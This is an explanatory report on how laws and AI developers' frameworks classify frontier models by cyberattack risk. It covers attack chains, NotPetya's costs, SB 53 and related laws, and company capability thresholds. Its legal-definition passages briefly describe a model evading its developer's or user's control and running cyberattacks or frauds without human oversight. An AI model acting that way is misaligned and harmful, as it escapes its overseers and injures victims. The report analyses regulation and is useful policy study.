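# AI-enabled cyberattacks with mass-harm potential: risk classification, design validation and corrective action

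## Large cyberattacks and how product-safety rules work

An AI-enabled cyberattack is an attack on computer systems in which an AI model helps a human attacker or acts on its own. Lawmakers worry most about mass-harm cyberattacks, which could cause dozens or more deaths or serious injuries, or about a billion dollars or more in damage. The models in question are frontier models, general-purpose AI models at or near the limit of current capability. Several laws define them using a threshold of 10^26 operations of training computation.

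Developers and lawmakers have begun to sort these models into risk classes based on the harm a model could cause. A model's class determines what its developer must do before and after release. Regulators have long classified medical devices this way, and much of the vocabulary in current AI proposals comes from medical-device regulation. Following the debate over AI models requires some knowledge of how large cyberattacks and product-safety rules work.

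### The stages of an attack

A cyberattack is a sequence of steps, and the attacker has to complete all of them. *Common cyber attacks* (2016), a paper from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), describes four stages. In the survey stage, the attacker looks for weaknesses in the target. In delivery, they get into a position to use a weakness, for instance by emailing a malicious attachment. In the breach, they use the weakness to gain access. In the last stage, called "affect", they do what they came to do, such as stealing data, moving money or shutting systems down.

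This sequence is the attack chain. Persistent attackers repeat it several times, using each computer they capture to look for a way into the next. MITRE's *ATT&CK Matrix for Enterprise*, a public catalogue of attacker behaviour, divides the same process more finely, into 14 goals from reconnaissance to impact. A defender who stops an attack early in the chain limits the damage. Help with one stage may be of little use to an attacker who then gets stuck at the next, so it matters how much of the chain an AI model can handle.

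A vulnerability is a weakness in a computer system that an attacker can use. Some are mistakes in the software's design or code, others are legitimate features that an attacker can misuse, and many result from user error, such as leaving a default password unchanged. An exploit is code that takes advantage of a vulnerability. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maker does not yet know about, so no patch (a corrective update) exists for it.

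Zero-days are valuable because they are secret. In 2016 NCSC reported that they sold for hundreds of thousands of pounds and were used by better-resourced attackers. Once defenders discover an exploit in use, other attackers copy it, sometimes within days, and it becomes an off-the-shelf tool. After that, the people at risk are those who have not installed the patch. Most attackers try off-the-shelf tools first because so many organisations neglect basic security.

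### How one attack reaches many victims

To cause very large-scale damage, an attacker needs either an unusually important target or a way to hit many targets at once.

Ransomware is malicious software that encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can demand payment for the key. Criminals can spread it widely, but an attack on a single victim can hurt thousands of others who depend on it. In 2021 ransomware stopped operations for several days at Colonial Pipeline, the largest pipeline system for refined oil products in the United States, and at JBS, a global beef processor.

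Self-spreading malware copies itself from computer to computer without anyone opening a file. The attacker's staff and working hours therefore don't limit how fast the attack grows, and the attacker may lose control of where it spreads.

In a supply-chain compromise, the attacker tampers with a product that many organisations already trust and install. The malicious code then reaches customers through the supplier's ordinary distribution channel.

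### NotPetya as a yardstick

NotPetya, released on 27 June 2017, combined a supply-chain compromise with self-spreading code and at first looked like ransomware. The White House blamed the Russian military for it in 2018 and called it "the most destructive and costly cyber-attack in history".

*Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020) traces how the NotPetya malware spread and what economic effects it had. The attackers planted a hidden entry point in an accounting program that Ukrainian firms widely used for tax reporting. The malware infected most companies operating in Ukraine and reached multinationals through their Ukrainian subsidiaries. It spread partly through an exploit that the US National Security Agency had developed and a hacking group had leaked two months earlier.

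Microsoft had already patched the vulnerability that NotPetya exploited, so it was no longer a zero-day. But installing the patch on most machines did not protect a firm, because NotPetya could collect passwords on one unpatched computer and use them to enter patched ones. The ransom demand was a pretence. The attackers had no way to track the decryption codes, and they aimed to paralyse Ukrainian banks, firms and government offices.

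Crosignani and colleagues identified eight listed companies outside Ukraine and Russia that the malware hit directly. Together, the eight lost roughly $1.8 billion. Merck, the drug maker, lost about $670 million, FedEx $400 million and the shipping company Maersk about $300 million. Maersk reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days while its staff handled most of the usual volume by hand. The advertising group WPP lost only about $15 million, in part because its systems were not fully integrated.

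NotPetya had a larger effect on firms it did not infect. The same economists compared customers of the eight companies with similar firms that had no such supplier, and conservatively estimated that the customers lost $7.3 billion in profits. The loss fell mainly on customers with few alternative suppliers.

The usual figure for total damage is $10 billion. Liberty Street Economics' *Cyberattacks and Supply Chain Disruptions* (2021), a post on the New York Fed's blog, repeats it without a breakdown, and it is hard to reconcile with other estimates. The security firm ESET placed 80% of the damage in Ukraine, according to Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018). If that were a share of the $10 billion, only $2 billion would remain for the rest of the world, and the eight companies' losses alone come to nearly that much, without counting their customers'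 losses. The $10 billion is therefore best read as an order of magnitude, though all of these figures put the damage well over $1 billion.

Money was not the only harm. In U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged in Connection with Worldwide Deployment* (2020), prosecutors alleged that NotPetya cut a Pennsylvania health system with two hospitals off from its cardiology, radiology and surgery computers for about a week. They described this as a threat to public health and safety, though they reported no deaths. (The charges against the six officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, are accusations and not a court's findings.)

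Serious incidents below this scale are now routine. The UK government reports that the National Cyber Security Centre managed 204 significant or highly significant incidents in the year to September 2025, or more than one every two days. These are incidents that seriously affect essential services, public safety or economic stability, and they can qualify with far less damage than NotPetya caused.

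### Office networks and control systems

The companies on that list lost mostly ordinary business computing, such as servers, PCs, email and invoicing. Engineers call this information technology and distinguish it from operational technology. NIST, the US standards agency, defines operational technology as programmable systems that interact with the physical environment. These systems run assembly lines, heating plants and transport networks, and open and close the circuit breakers on a power grid.

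NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) puts data protection first for office networks, but for control systems it puts human safety first, followed by protection of the physical process. Operators of continuous industrial processes often cannot reboot a faulty machine as an office usually can, and may have to plan an outage days or weeks ahead. Control equipment also commonly stays in service for 10 to 15 years, and sometimes longer, compared with three to five years for office components.

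Patching industrial control systems is slow, partly because the vendor and the plant operator both have to test a patch thoroughly before anyone installs it. *Cyber Insurance*, a 2022 report by the US Congress's audit office (GAO), adds that many control systems contain old components whose designers did not consider cyberattacks, and that energy companies may delay patches because the equipment has to keep running. Vulnerabilities can therefore stay open much longer in a power plant than in an office.

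Control systems used to be isolated from outside networks, which made up for some of these weaknesses. Operators have since connected many of them to business networks for remote access and easier maintenance, so an intruder who breaks into the business network may be able to reach the control systems.

An attacker who reaches the plant still has more to do before they could kill anyone. Chemical works, refineries and nuclear sites typically have a separate safety system that brings the process to a safe state when a measurement crosses a set limit. Traditionally this system had no connection to the ordinary controls, although some modern designs allow the two to communicate. To cause an explosion rather than just a stoppage, an attacker would generally have to defeat the safety system too and understand the physical process in some detail. Some attacks do have physical effects, however.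 The U.S. Department of Justice attributed blackouts in Ukraine to two other pieces of malware from the same alleged group, used in attacks on the power grid between December 2015 and December 2016.

### The cycle of product-safety regulation

Product-safety regulation works as a cycle. A regulator classifies products by hazard and sets duties for each class. Someone checks that the maker has met those duties, before sale if the hazard warrants it. The maker and the regulator then monitor the product in use, and the maker corrects the faults they find. What they learn can change the product's design or the rules for later products.

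Under US medical-device law, for example, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has sorted about 1,700 generic types of device into three classes (FDA, *Classify Your Medical Device*). FDA's *Regulatory Controls* lists the requirements for each class. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) gives the tongue depressor as an example of the lowest class and the deep brain implant as an example of the highest.

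| Class | Risk | Approximate number of device types | Example | Duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Low to moderate | 780 | Tongue depressor | General controls |
| II | Moderate to high | 800 | Clinical mercury thermometer | General controls and special controls |
| III | High | 120 | Deep brain implant | General controls and premarket approval |

General controls apply to every device unless a regulation grants an exemption. They include registration, good manufacturing practice, reports of adverse events and of any removal or correction, and the FDA's power to order a recall. About 74% of Class I device types are exempt from premarket notification, so the FDA does not examine them before they go on sale.

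Special controls are the extra requirements for Class II, and they vary by device. The FDA may set a performance standard, demand particular test data or labelling, or require the maker to monitor the product after sale. Most makers of Class II devices must also notify the agency before marketing them. The maker has to show in that notification that the device is substantially equivalent to one already lawfully on the market, according to ISPOR's *Medical Devices and in Vitro Diagnostics*, a guide from a health-economics society. A device that is not substantially equivalent goes into Class III.

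Class III devices require premarket approval, which means that the maker generally needs the FDA's consent before selling them. The class includes devices that sustain life, devices that may pose an unreasonable risk that lesser controls cannot contain, and devices about which too little is known. By default, it also includes any type of device that was not on the market before the 1976 amendments to the law.

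Most of the extra duties for riskier products apply before sale. Any device maker can face a recall, even one that makes tongue depressors, but normally only makers of high-risk devices such as brain implants need approval before selling them.

Two terms from this tradition recur in the debate about AI. Design validation means showing that the finished product is safe and fit for use under real or realistic conditions. Corrective action means removing the cause of a detected fault and checking that the remedy worked. Raji and colleagues describe how device makers must document each stage of design, including validation, in a file that auditors can inspect, and update its risk assessment as new hazards emerge. They proposed similar records for companies' internal audits of their AI systems.

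The analogy is weak on classification, because the FDA classifies a device largely by its intended use and a frontier model has no single intended use. Raji and colleagues note that the same algorithm could carry very different risks depending on whether it is meant to identify cats or tumours. The developer of a frontier model does not intend a cyberattack, but someone with bad intentions can use a model that works exactly as designed to carry one out. Comparison with products already on the market is also less reassuring for a frontier model, because the doubt is about its new abilities.

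Officials have still taken the medical-device model seriously. *Food and Drug Regulation* (2024), part of a report by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), recommended considering both premarket review and reporting after release, at least for high-risk AI. It also acknowledged that premarket notification could slow or discourage development, and that an incident database could fill up with trivial reports without a careful definition of what belonged in it.

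That recommendation was not binding. The law now imposes some duties to validate and correct AI models with cyber capabilities. Other duties come from frameworks that companies write and can change themselves, and the rest are still proposals. A developer can be penalized for ignoring a statute but may face little more than criticism for departing from its own framework.

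## Which cyberattacks count as mass harm

California now requires the largest AI developers to assess and manage "catastrophic risk", and New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that begin to take effect in January 2027. Even a very costly cyberattack can fall outside the definition of that term, in which case it creates no duty under these laws.

California wrote its version first. SB 53, which became law in September 2025 and which AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces, covers a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to a large loss in a single incident. Either more than 50 people must die or suffer serious injuries, or the damaged and lost property must add up to over $1 billion. The incident must also involve the model doing something on a short list:

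- giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon (the weapons clause);
- carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision (the autonomy clause);
- evading the control of its developer or user (the control clause).

New York's governor signed one version of the RAISE Act in December 2025 and a negotiated replacement in March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The definition in New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026), which takes effect on January 1, 2027, matches California's almost word for word. Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026 (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). The law firm note *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine,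 2026) calls the Illinois definition "virtually identical" to the other two.

The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would set a federal definition. The July text (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026) copies most of California's definition but adds cyber weapons to the weapons clause. Representative Jay Obernolte and colleagues introduced the bill on July 23, 2026 (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). In mid-September it was still in committee, and Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

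The European Union's AI Act, which is binding, instead uses the term "systemic risk" for dangers that are specific to the most capable general-purpose models, could spread at scale and could significantly affect the EU market. The effects may be on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Act sets no minimum number of victims or financial loss. A voluntary code of practice from 2025 lists cyber offence among the systemic risks that developers should assess, which includes making large attacks much easier for malicious people to carry out.

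The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a voluntary company document, sets a much higher bar for "severe harm" than the American laws set for catastrophic risk. Either thousands of people must die or suffer grave injuries, or the economic damage must run to hundreds of billions of dollars.

| Definition | Status | Casualties | Money | Single incident required | Covers a human attacker whom AI helps |
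|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Law | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries | More than $1 billion in property damage or loss | Yes | Only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight, or evades control |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Law, effective January 2027 | Same | Same | Yes | Same |
| Illinois SB 315 | Law, mostly effective January 2027 | Same | Same | Yes | Same |
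| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text | Pending bill | Same | Same | Yes | Yes, for non-public help with a "cyber weapon" |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Binding law and voluntary code | No figure | No figure | No | Yes |
| OpenAI Preparedness Framework, 2025 | Voluntary | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries | Hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage | Not stated | Yes |

### Human attackers with AI help

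Suppose a criminal uses a frontier model to write attack code, picks the targets himself, and cuts power to a region in winter, killing two hundred people. This attack probably falls outside all three states' definitions of catastrophic risk.

The weapons clause covers only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so it doesn't apply here. The autonomy clause covers cyberattacks only when they lack meaningful human oversight, and a human directed the work throughout. The control clause doesn't apply either, because the model did what its user wanted.

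This result is odd because the California legislature's findings in SB 53 list AI-enabled hacking among the possible sources of catastrophic risk. The findings explain why the legislature acted, and a court might consult them to interpret an ambiguous word, but they don't add a missing clause to the definition.

The autonomy clause could be read more broadly, as concerning how the model's conduct was supervised, regardless of who started the model. An attacker who gives an AI agent a goal and leaves it to run has arguably not supervised it, so the attack would count. But none of the three laws defines "meaningful". This reading would also have a perverse result, because the law would be less likely to cover an attack the more closely a criminal directed the model, even if the harm to victims were the same.

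The gap between autonomous and assisted attacks is narrower in practice, because developers have to judge the risk before any harm occurs, and a model that can run a whole attack alone can also help a person run one. Testing for autonomous attacks will therefore reveal much of the danger from assisted ones. The gap is widest for a model that is too unreliable to attack alone but good enough to save a skilled team months of work.

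Company frameworks may fill some of that gap, since they can cover assisted attacks even where the law doesn't require it. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for failing to comply with its own framework. However, the statute defines a framework as protocols for managing catastrophic risk, so a developer could argue that its promises about assisted attacks fall outside that definition and that the state cannot enforce them.

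An early New York State Senate print of the 2025 RAISE bill was broader than the amended act. It covered criminal conduct, including aiding and abetting, by a model acting with "limited" human intervention. It also covered harm inflicted by a person if the developer's activities had made it "substantially easier or more likely" for that person to inflict it. This second provision, which has no equivalent in the amended act, is close to a legal test for uplift, the extra harm an attacker can do with the model compared with the tools available without it.

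The FRONTIER Act would restore some of this coverage. Its weapons clause includes help with developing or releasing a cyber weapon if that help "is not publicly available". The clause would probably cover the case of the criminal who had a model write his attack code.

The definitions section of the July text defines neither "cyber weapon" nor "cyberattack". Malware that destroys power equipment surely qualifies as a weapon, but it is much less certain that a convincing fraudulent email or a list of stolen passwords does. "Development or release" also fits code better than it fits attack steps such as surveying a target or moving between compromised computers. An intruder who gets in with a stolen password and then uses the victim's own administrative tools may do enormous damage without using anything that looks like a weapon.

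The wording also matters for the states. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, the bill's preemption clause, which limits what states may require, is aimed at statutes like those in California, New York and Illinois. If Congress enacted the bill, the federal definition, including a court's interpretation of "cyber weapon", could become the one that applies nationwide.

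### What the figures count

The statutes require death or serious injury to more than 50 people, so exactly 50 is not enough, and they give a serious injury the same weight as a death. Official summaries are less precise. Trahan's office writes "50+" deaths or serious injuries, and an analysis of SB 53 by the state assembly's privacy committee mentions only deaths in its opening summary. None of the definitions sections specifies how bad an injury must be to count as "serious". This matters for a cyberattack on a hospital, where delayed treatment might harm many patients but kill few.

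The dollar figure covers "damage to, or loss of, property", and New York's definitions, like the others, include intangible property. Wiped software, destroyed data and stolen money can therefore plausibly count, even if the attack breaks nothing physical.

It is less clear whether lost business counts as mass harm. A factory that stands idle for a week loses profits, but its machines and stock may be intact. American courts often treat lost profits separately from property damage in negligence cases, and a developer would have good reason to argue for the same distinction here. The $7.3 billion in profits that uninfected customers lost would be the hardest part of NotPetya's cost to include.

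A fall in a company's share price does not count toward the damage figure. California's act expressly excludes the lost value of equity, as do the FRONTIER Act and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The amending bill from the New York State Senate (2026) has a section headed "Loss of equity". The exclusion is sensible, because share prices fall for many reasons and the fall may partly reflect losses that the damage figure already includes. Press reports of billions "wiped off" a victim's value therefore can't be used to judge whether an attack met the threshold.

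Both figures are fixed, while regulators keep other parts of the definitions under review. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions of frontier model and frontier developer every year, but the statute doesn't require it to review the definition of catastrophic risk. Under the FRONTIER Act, a new Commerce Department official could raise the computing, revenue and spending thresholds, and would have to take inflation into account, but couldn't change the billion-dollar harm figure. Inflation would slowly lower that figure in real terms unless legislators raised it.

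The phrase "single incident" probably affects which attacks count more than either number does, yet none of the four American texts defines it. Self-spreading malware that hits 5,000 companies in a day looks like one incident, while 5,000 separate break-ins over a year by the same group with the same model look like many. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) noted that the June 2026 discussion draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act did not require a single incident. The July bill added that requirement.

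The developer's activities must "materially contribute" to the loss. They need not be the only cause, so a developer can't avoid responsibility by pointing out that the attacker also needed other tools and some luck. The laws also exclude harm from a model combined with other software if the model didn't materially contribute to it. The texts give no percentage or method for deciding what is material.

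The last element is the exclusion for public information. A risk does not count if it comes from information in the model's output that anyone could find, in substantially similar form, from a source other than a foundation model (the broad type of model that includes frontier models). A developer therefore cannot defend itself by showing that a rival's chatbot gives the same answer.

The exclusion was added to SB 53 late. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists it among the changes that narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns, along with the exclusions for lost equity and lawful federal activity. The exclusion could matter a great deal for cyberattacks, because defenders publish so much about vulnerabilities, sometimes including working exploits. But its wording covers "information" and doesn't mention conduct, so it doesn't apply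 when a model reads a public description of a flaw and then breaks into a thousand networks unsupervised.

The same distinction matters for assistance under the federal bill. Every fact in a tutorial may be public even when patient, tailored help with an attacker's problem is not. A developer would want to treat that help as repackaged information, while a regulator would want to treat it as a service that search engines didn't provide. The regulator's reading seems better to me in principle, but the bill's text allows both.

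### Hard cases

On June 3, 2024, a ransomware group called Qilin attacked Synnovis, a company that runs blood tests for several large London hospitals. The hospitals postponed more than 10,000 outpatient appointments and about 1,700 planned procedures. A year later, the trust that runs King's College Hospital confirmed that a patient had died unexpectedly during the disruption. A long wait for a blood test result was one of several contributing factors.

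Nobody has publicly tied that attack to AI. Even if a frontier model had carried it out unsupervised, it would fall far short of the American thresholds, with one confirmed death and about £33 million in costs to Synnovis by the company's own estimate.

The statutes don't require the attack to kill anyone directly, so a death from a delayed test can count, but the link is harder to prove. Linking a single death to the attack took an investigation, and the delay was only one factor in that death. If an attack closed laboratories across a country for months, statisticians might estimate hundreds of extra deaths but be unable to identify most of the people who died. It is unclear from the definitions whether an estimate would suffice. Developers have only estimates before release, so it would be strange to reject them in a risk assessment, but a developer facing a penalty after an attack would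 contest them.

If an unsupervised model ran ten thousand frauds with an average loss slightly over $100,000, the total would exceed the laws' billion-dollar threshold. The autonomy clause would fit well, since it expressly includes theft by false pretense. The obstacle is the "single incident" requirement. A prosecutor might argue that one AI agent running one campaign is one incident, but the more natural reading is that ten thousand victims, deceived on different days with different stories, make ten thousand incidents. The prosecutor would not have needed to argue that the campaign was one incident under the June draft.

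The theft of 300 million personal records, a much larger version of the recent theft from Mexican government agencies, might not count as property "damage" or "loss". Data is plausibly intangible property, but the owner of copied data still has it. The threshold would be a little over $3.33 per record. The costs of notifying people, replacing credentials and settling lawsuits could exceed that, but a court would have to decide whether expenses that follow from the theft are property losses. Later frauds committed with the records might be separate incidents. The EU's definition handles this case more easily because it includes effects on fundamental rights, which in EU law include the protection of personal data.

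Whether a power cut counts as mass harm depends on what it interrupts. Spoiled food and damaged equipment are property losses, but closed shops and idle factories mostly lose sales. An attack could therefore cost a region $3 billion but cause less than $1 billion in losses that clearly count. In a cold winter, the same cut might kill more than 50 people and qualify regardless of the financial loss. OpenAI's "economic damage" would include the lost sales, but $3 billion is far below its threshold of hundreds of billions.

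The last case is an attack in which AI did one stage of ten. It is tempting to call that a 10% contribution, but an attacker has to complete the whole chain, so what matters is how hard that stage was. Suppose an attacker has a 90% chance of completing each of nine stages and a 5% chance at the tenth, and that the stages are independent. The chance of completing the attack is about 2%. If a model raises the difficult stage to 90%, the overall chance rises to about 35%, roughly 18 times higher. If the attacker already had a 90% chance at every stage and the model raised one of them to 99%, the overall chance would go from about 35% to 38%. (The figures are invented, but the arithmetic holds for any chain of this kind.)

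The help was surely material if it removed the bottleneck, and probably wasn't if it made an easy stage slightly easier. Even so, the bottleneck case might not count under the state laws, because humans ran the other nine stages and presumably supervised the model in the tenth. Under the FRONTIER Act, it would count if the stage involved developing or releasing a cyber weapon and the help was not publicly available. The Act could therefore count one attack but not another in which the help was equally decisive, because one attacker needed malware and the other needed help finding the right employee to deceive.

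### One large attack or many small ones

Supporters of a high threshold have a reasonable case. Developers need to know in advance which risks to study, and a fixed number is easier to plan around than a phrase like "significant impact". A low threshold would also cover much ordinary crime, for which police, banks and regulators already have laws. Officials could then receive more reports of minor fraud than they can handle, a danger NTIA raised when it considered an AI incident database.

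There is also a political argument for a limited definition, which is that it does more once enacted than a broader one that a governor vetoes. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a more ambitious bill, in 2024. SB 53, which the committee's analysis describes as much narrower and "very light-touch", became law.

But AI may do much of its damage by making medium-sized attacks cheaper to carry out and more frequent. A hundred attacks causing $50 million in damage each would add up to $5 billion, but none would reach the threshold. Each victim, such as a hospital, council or manufacturer, would see only its own losses. If the developer ran the model as a service, it might be the only party able to see that many of the attacks involved the same users or exploited the same weak safeguard. Because the threshold applies to a "single incident", the developer can leave that pattern out of its assessment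 of catastrophic risk.

The definitions also leave out harm from models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. Attackers who want to run many cheap attacks have little need for the most powerful model. The California legislature's findings in SB 53 acknowledge that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and may need further legislation.

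Lawmakers could account for accumulated harm without lowering the billion-dollar threshold by adding up the losses over a year from one criminal operation, or from one uncorrected weakness in a model's safeguards. Those losses would be hard to trace to a particular model, because victims rarely know which model an attacker used and the developer of an open-weight model has no usage logs to check. The rule would still direct attention to harm that developers can sometimes detect and stop early.

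OpenAI's threshold, hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, excludes even more attacks. NotPetya, the costliest attack on record, is usually estimated to have caused $10 billion in damage, and it would have had to cause at least twenty times as much to reach that threshold. A company that assessed cyber risk only against OpenAI's figure could classify a repeat of NotPetya as less than severe.

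## How developers sort models into cyber risk classes

OpenAI's figure of hundreds of billions of dollars describes the harm the company wants to prevent. A new model hasn't caused any harm yet, so developers and lawmakers classify it by one of three substitutes for actual harm. The first is size, measured by the computing power used to train the model or by the money its developer earns or spends. The second is capability, meaning what the model can do in tests. The third is outcome, an estimate of how much harm the model would add to what attackers already cause.

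American statutes sort models first by size, OpenAI by capability and Google DeepMind by outcome. The same model can therefore be in a high class under one scheme and unclassified under another.

### Size tiers in the law

California's SB 53 counts later fine-tuning towards the 10^26-operation threshold for a frontier model. A developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Only large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk.

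New York's amended RAISE Act uses the same two figures. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 instead covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power for training. The pending FRONTIER Act has thresholds for computing, revenue and spending.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. A developer can contest that presumption, and the European Commission can also classify models below that threshold as systemic-risk models.

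Size is easy to measure and a developer can estimate it before training, so a lawyer can determine whether the law applies without any tests. But size is only a rough indicator of danger. If two companies trained identical models, California could require a published framework from only the one with more revenue. A smaller model trained mainly on security work might be better at attacks than a much larger general one.

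These tiers therefore mostly determine who has to assess risk, rather than how dangerous a model is. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic capabilities, which can have several tiers. The statute sets no cyber threshold, so developers write their own.

### Capability levels

Sixteen companies agreed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish safety policies for their most capable models, and four joined later. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research group that tests AI models, compares the twelve policies that companies had published by December 2025. Nine of the twelve, all except those of Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA, contain capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that move a model into a higher class.

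OpenAI has the most detailed cyber classes. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks cybersecurity as one of three areas of capability and sets two levels for each area, High and Critical.

A model reaches High in cybersecurity if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". The framework's two examples are automatically running whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, meaning systems whose owners have made some effort to close off weak points, and automatically finding and exploiting vulnerabilities that matter in real operations.

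Critical also has two tests, and a model needs to pass only one. A model passes the first if, when equipped with tools, it can find zero-days of every severity in many hardened critical systems and write working exploits for them with no human involved. It passes the second if it can invent a new attack strategy and carry it out from start to finish against a hardened target, given only a broad goal.

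OpenAI uses High for capabilities that make existing threats significantly worse and Critical for those that create a new kind of threat "with no ready precedent". For a High model, the company promises security controls during development and strong safeguards before release. For a Critical model, it also promises safeguards during development, even if it has no plans to release the model.

A forum post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, criticised both levels. It said that High sounded vague and, by referring to "automating" attacks, might miss a model that greatly strengthened human attackers before it could automate attacks. It also said that Critical sounded extremely high. The criticism of High is only partly right, since the framework introduces automation with the word "including", which leaves room for other ways to remove a bottleneck. But the framework does not specify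 how much help to human attackers would be enough. As for Critical, OpenAI put a model in that class less than 17 months after it published the threshold.

Microsoft also has High and Critical levels for cyber, but defines them largely by whom the model helps. A model is Critical if it gives a low-skilled person meaningful help in finding and exploiting major vulnerabilities, or lets a well-funded expert team attack hardened targets in new ways. Amazon has a single threshold, which a model crosses if it enables a moderately skilled person, roughly someone with an undergraduate's knowledge of the field, to discover valuable new vulnerabilities and automate their exploitation.

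Magic, a small developer of coding models, set a numerical threshold. One test is whether the model makes it at least ten times cheaper for a malicious expert to find zero-days or break critical infrastructure. Another is whether a talented student using the model, with three months and $1 million of computing, could have a substantial chance of breaking critical infrastructure. The figures are debatable, but outside experts could at least argue about whether a model had reached them.

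### Outcome levels, and Anthropic's missing class

Google DeepMind has one cyber level, called cyber uplift level 1. In version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025, a model reaches that level when it provides "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale". The company measures uplift against a world without generative AI. The standard is voluntary, like OpenAI's.

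Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, classify DeepMind's level as outcome-based and OpenAI's levels as capability-based. They think DeepMind's level and OpenAI's High describe roughly the same harm, but that a model could reach High without reaching DeepMind's level. For instance, a model might automate attacks very well but add little harm because criminals already had tools that could do this. OpenAI's Critical level has no counterpart at DeepMind or Anthropic.

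The distinction between classifying models by capability and by harm is not absolute. DeepMind describes its levels as the minimum set of capabilities a model needs to cause severe harm if no safeguards are in place. Like the other developers, it tests for capabilities, but it uses harm to decide where to set the threshold. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) accordingly lists DeepMind among the capability-based developers and treats Meta as the exception.

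Meta starts from outcomes it wants to prevent and writes scenarios for each. The first is the fully automated compromise of a fully patched company network that follows best security practice. The second is the automated discovery and exploitation of flaws that would take an expert team a month or more to find in popular, well-protected software. The third is large-scale fraud, automated from start to finish, for much less than criminals now pay for it. Meta puts a model in its highest class if the model would "uniquely enable" one of these scenarios, and in a lower class depending on how far it would help someone towards one.

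Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has no cyber class. In version 2.2, from May 2025, Anthropic listed cyber operations as a capability that needed investigation, but said the right threshold and safeguards were not yet clear. Anterola and colleagues compared the policies in July 2026 and found that version 3.0, from February 2026, dropped the category without settling the question. Anthropic still tests its models for cyber ability, but under that policy no test result would require it to add safeguards.

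In December 2025 Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which sorts AI-enabled cyber offence into risk tiers, according to Jackson and colleagues. OpenAI also has a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. It serves as the framework that California requires and as a public summary of OpenAI's safety framework for the EU's code of practice, and it overlaps only partly with the Preparedness Framework.

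California's fines apply to the Frontier Governance Framework, while the High and Critical levels come from the voluntary Preparedness Framework. So a promise attached to a Critical rating is probably enforceable only to the extent that the Frontier Governance Framework repeats it.

### The tiers that the EU code asks for

The EU's code of practice requires developers that sign it to define their own tiers for each systemic risk, including cyber offence. The tiers must be measurable and must refer to the model's capabilities. They may also include risk estimates or the model's propensities, meaning what it tends to do. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached.

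Signing the code is a recognised way to show compliance with the AI Act, but two signatories can define quite different tiers and both comply.

A released model has now reached Critical, the top cyber level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Because the code requires a tier that has not yet been reached, a developer that used only the framework's two levels would have to add a third to comply.

### One model in ten schemes

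In a hypothetical case, a developer with revenue of $300 million last year trained a model using 3 × 10^26 operations. The model can break into a reasonably well-defended company network by itself, using previously unknown flaws it finds in ordinary business software. An expert team would need about a week to find the same flaws. A beginner can operate the model, and it cuts the cost of an expert's work by two-thirds. It fails against hardened targets such as the best-protected browsers. The developer estimates that, without safeguards, attackers using the model would do $200 million more damage a year than they would without generative AI.

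| Scheme | Status | Basis | Where the model lands |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Law | Size | Frontier model, but its developer is not "large" and need not publish a framework |
| EU AI Act | Law | Size | Presumed to carry systemic risk |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary | Capability, with other measures allowed | Whichever tier the developer has written for it |
| OpenAI | Voluntary | Capability | High |
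| Microsoft | Voluntary | Capability, by the attacker's skill | Probably Critical |
| Amazon | Voluntary | Capability, by the attacker's skill | Probably over its only threshold |
| Magic | Voluntary | Capability, partly by cost | Probably below its threshold |
| Meta | Voluntary | Outcome | Below the top class |
| Google DeepMind | Voluntary | Outcome | Probably below its only cyber level |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 | Voluntary | None for cyber | No cyber class |

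Microsoft's and OpenAI's frameworks put this model in different classes, although both use the same class names. The model meets Microsoft's threshold for Critical because it enables a beginner to exploit major vulnerabilities, but it doesn't meet OpenAI's, which requires the ability to defeat hardened critical systems. Readers therefore learn little from a headline that calls a model "Critical" unless it also names the framework.

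The DeepMind result is the least certain because the framework doesn't define "severe scale". If $200 million a year counts as severe, the model crosses the threshold.

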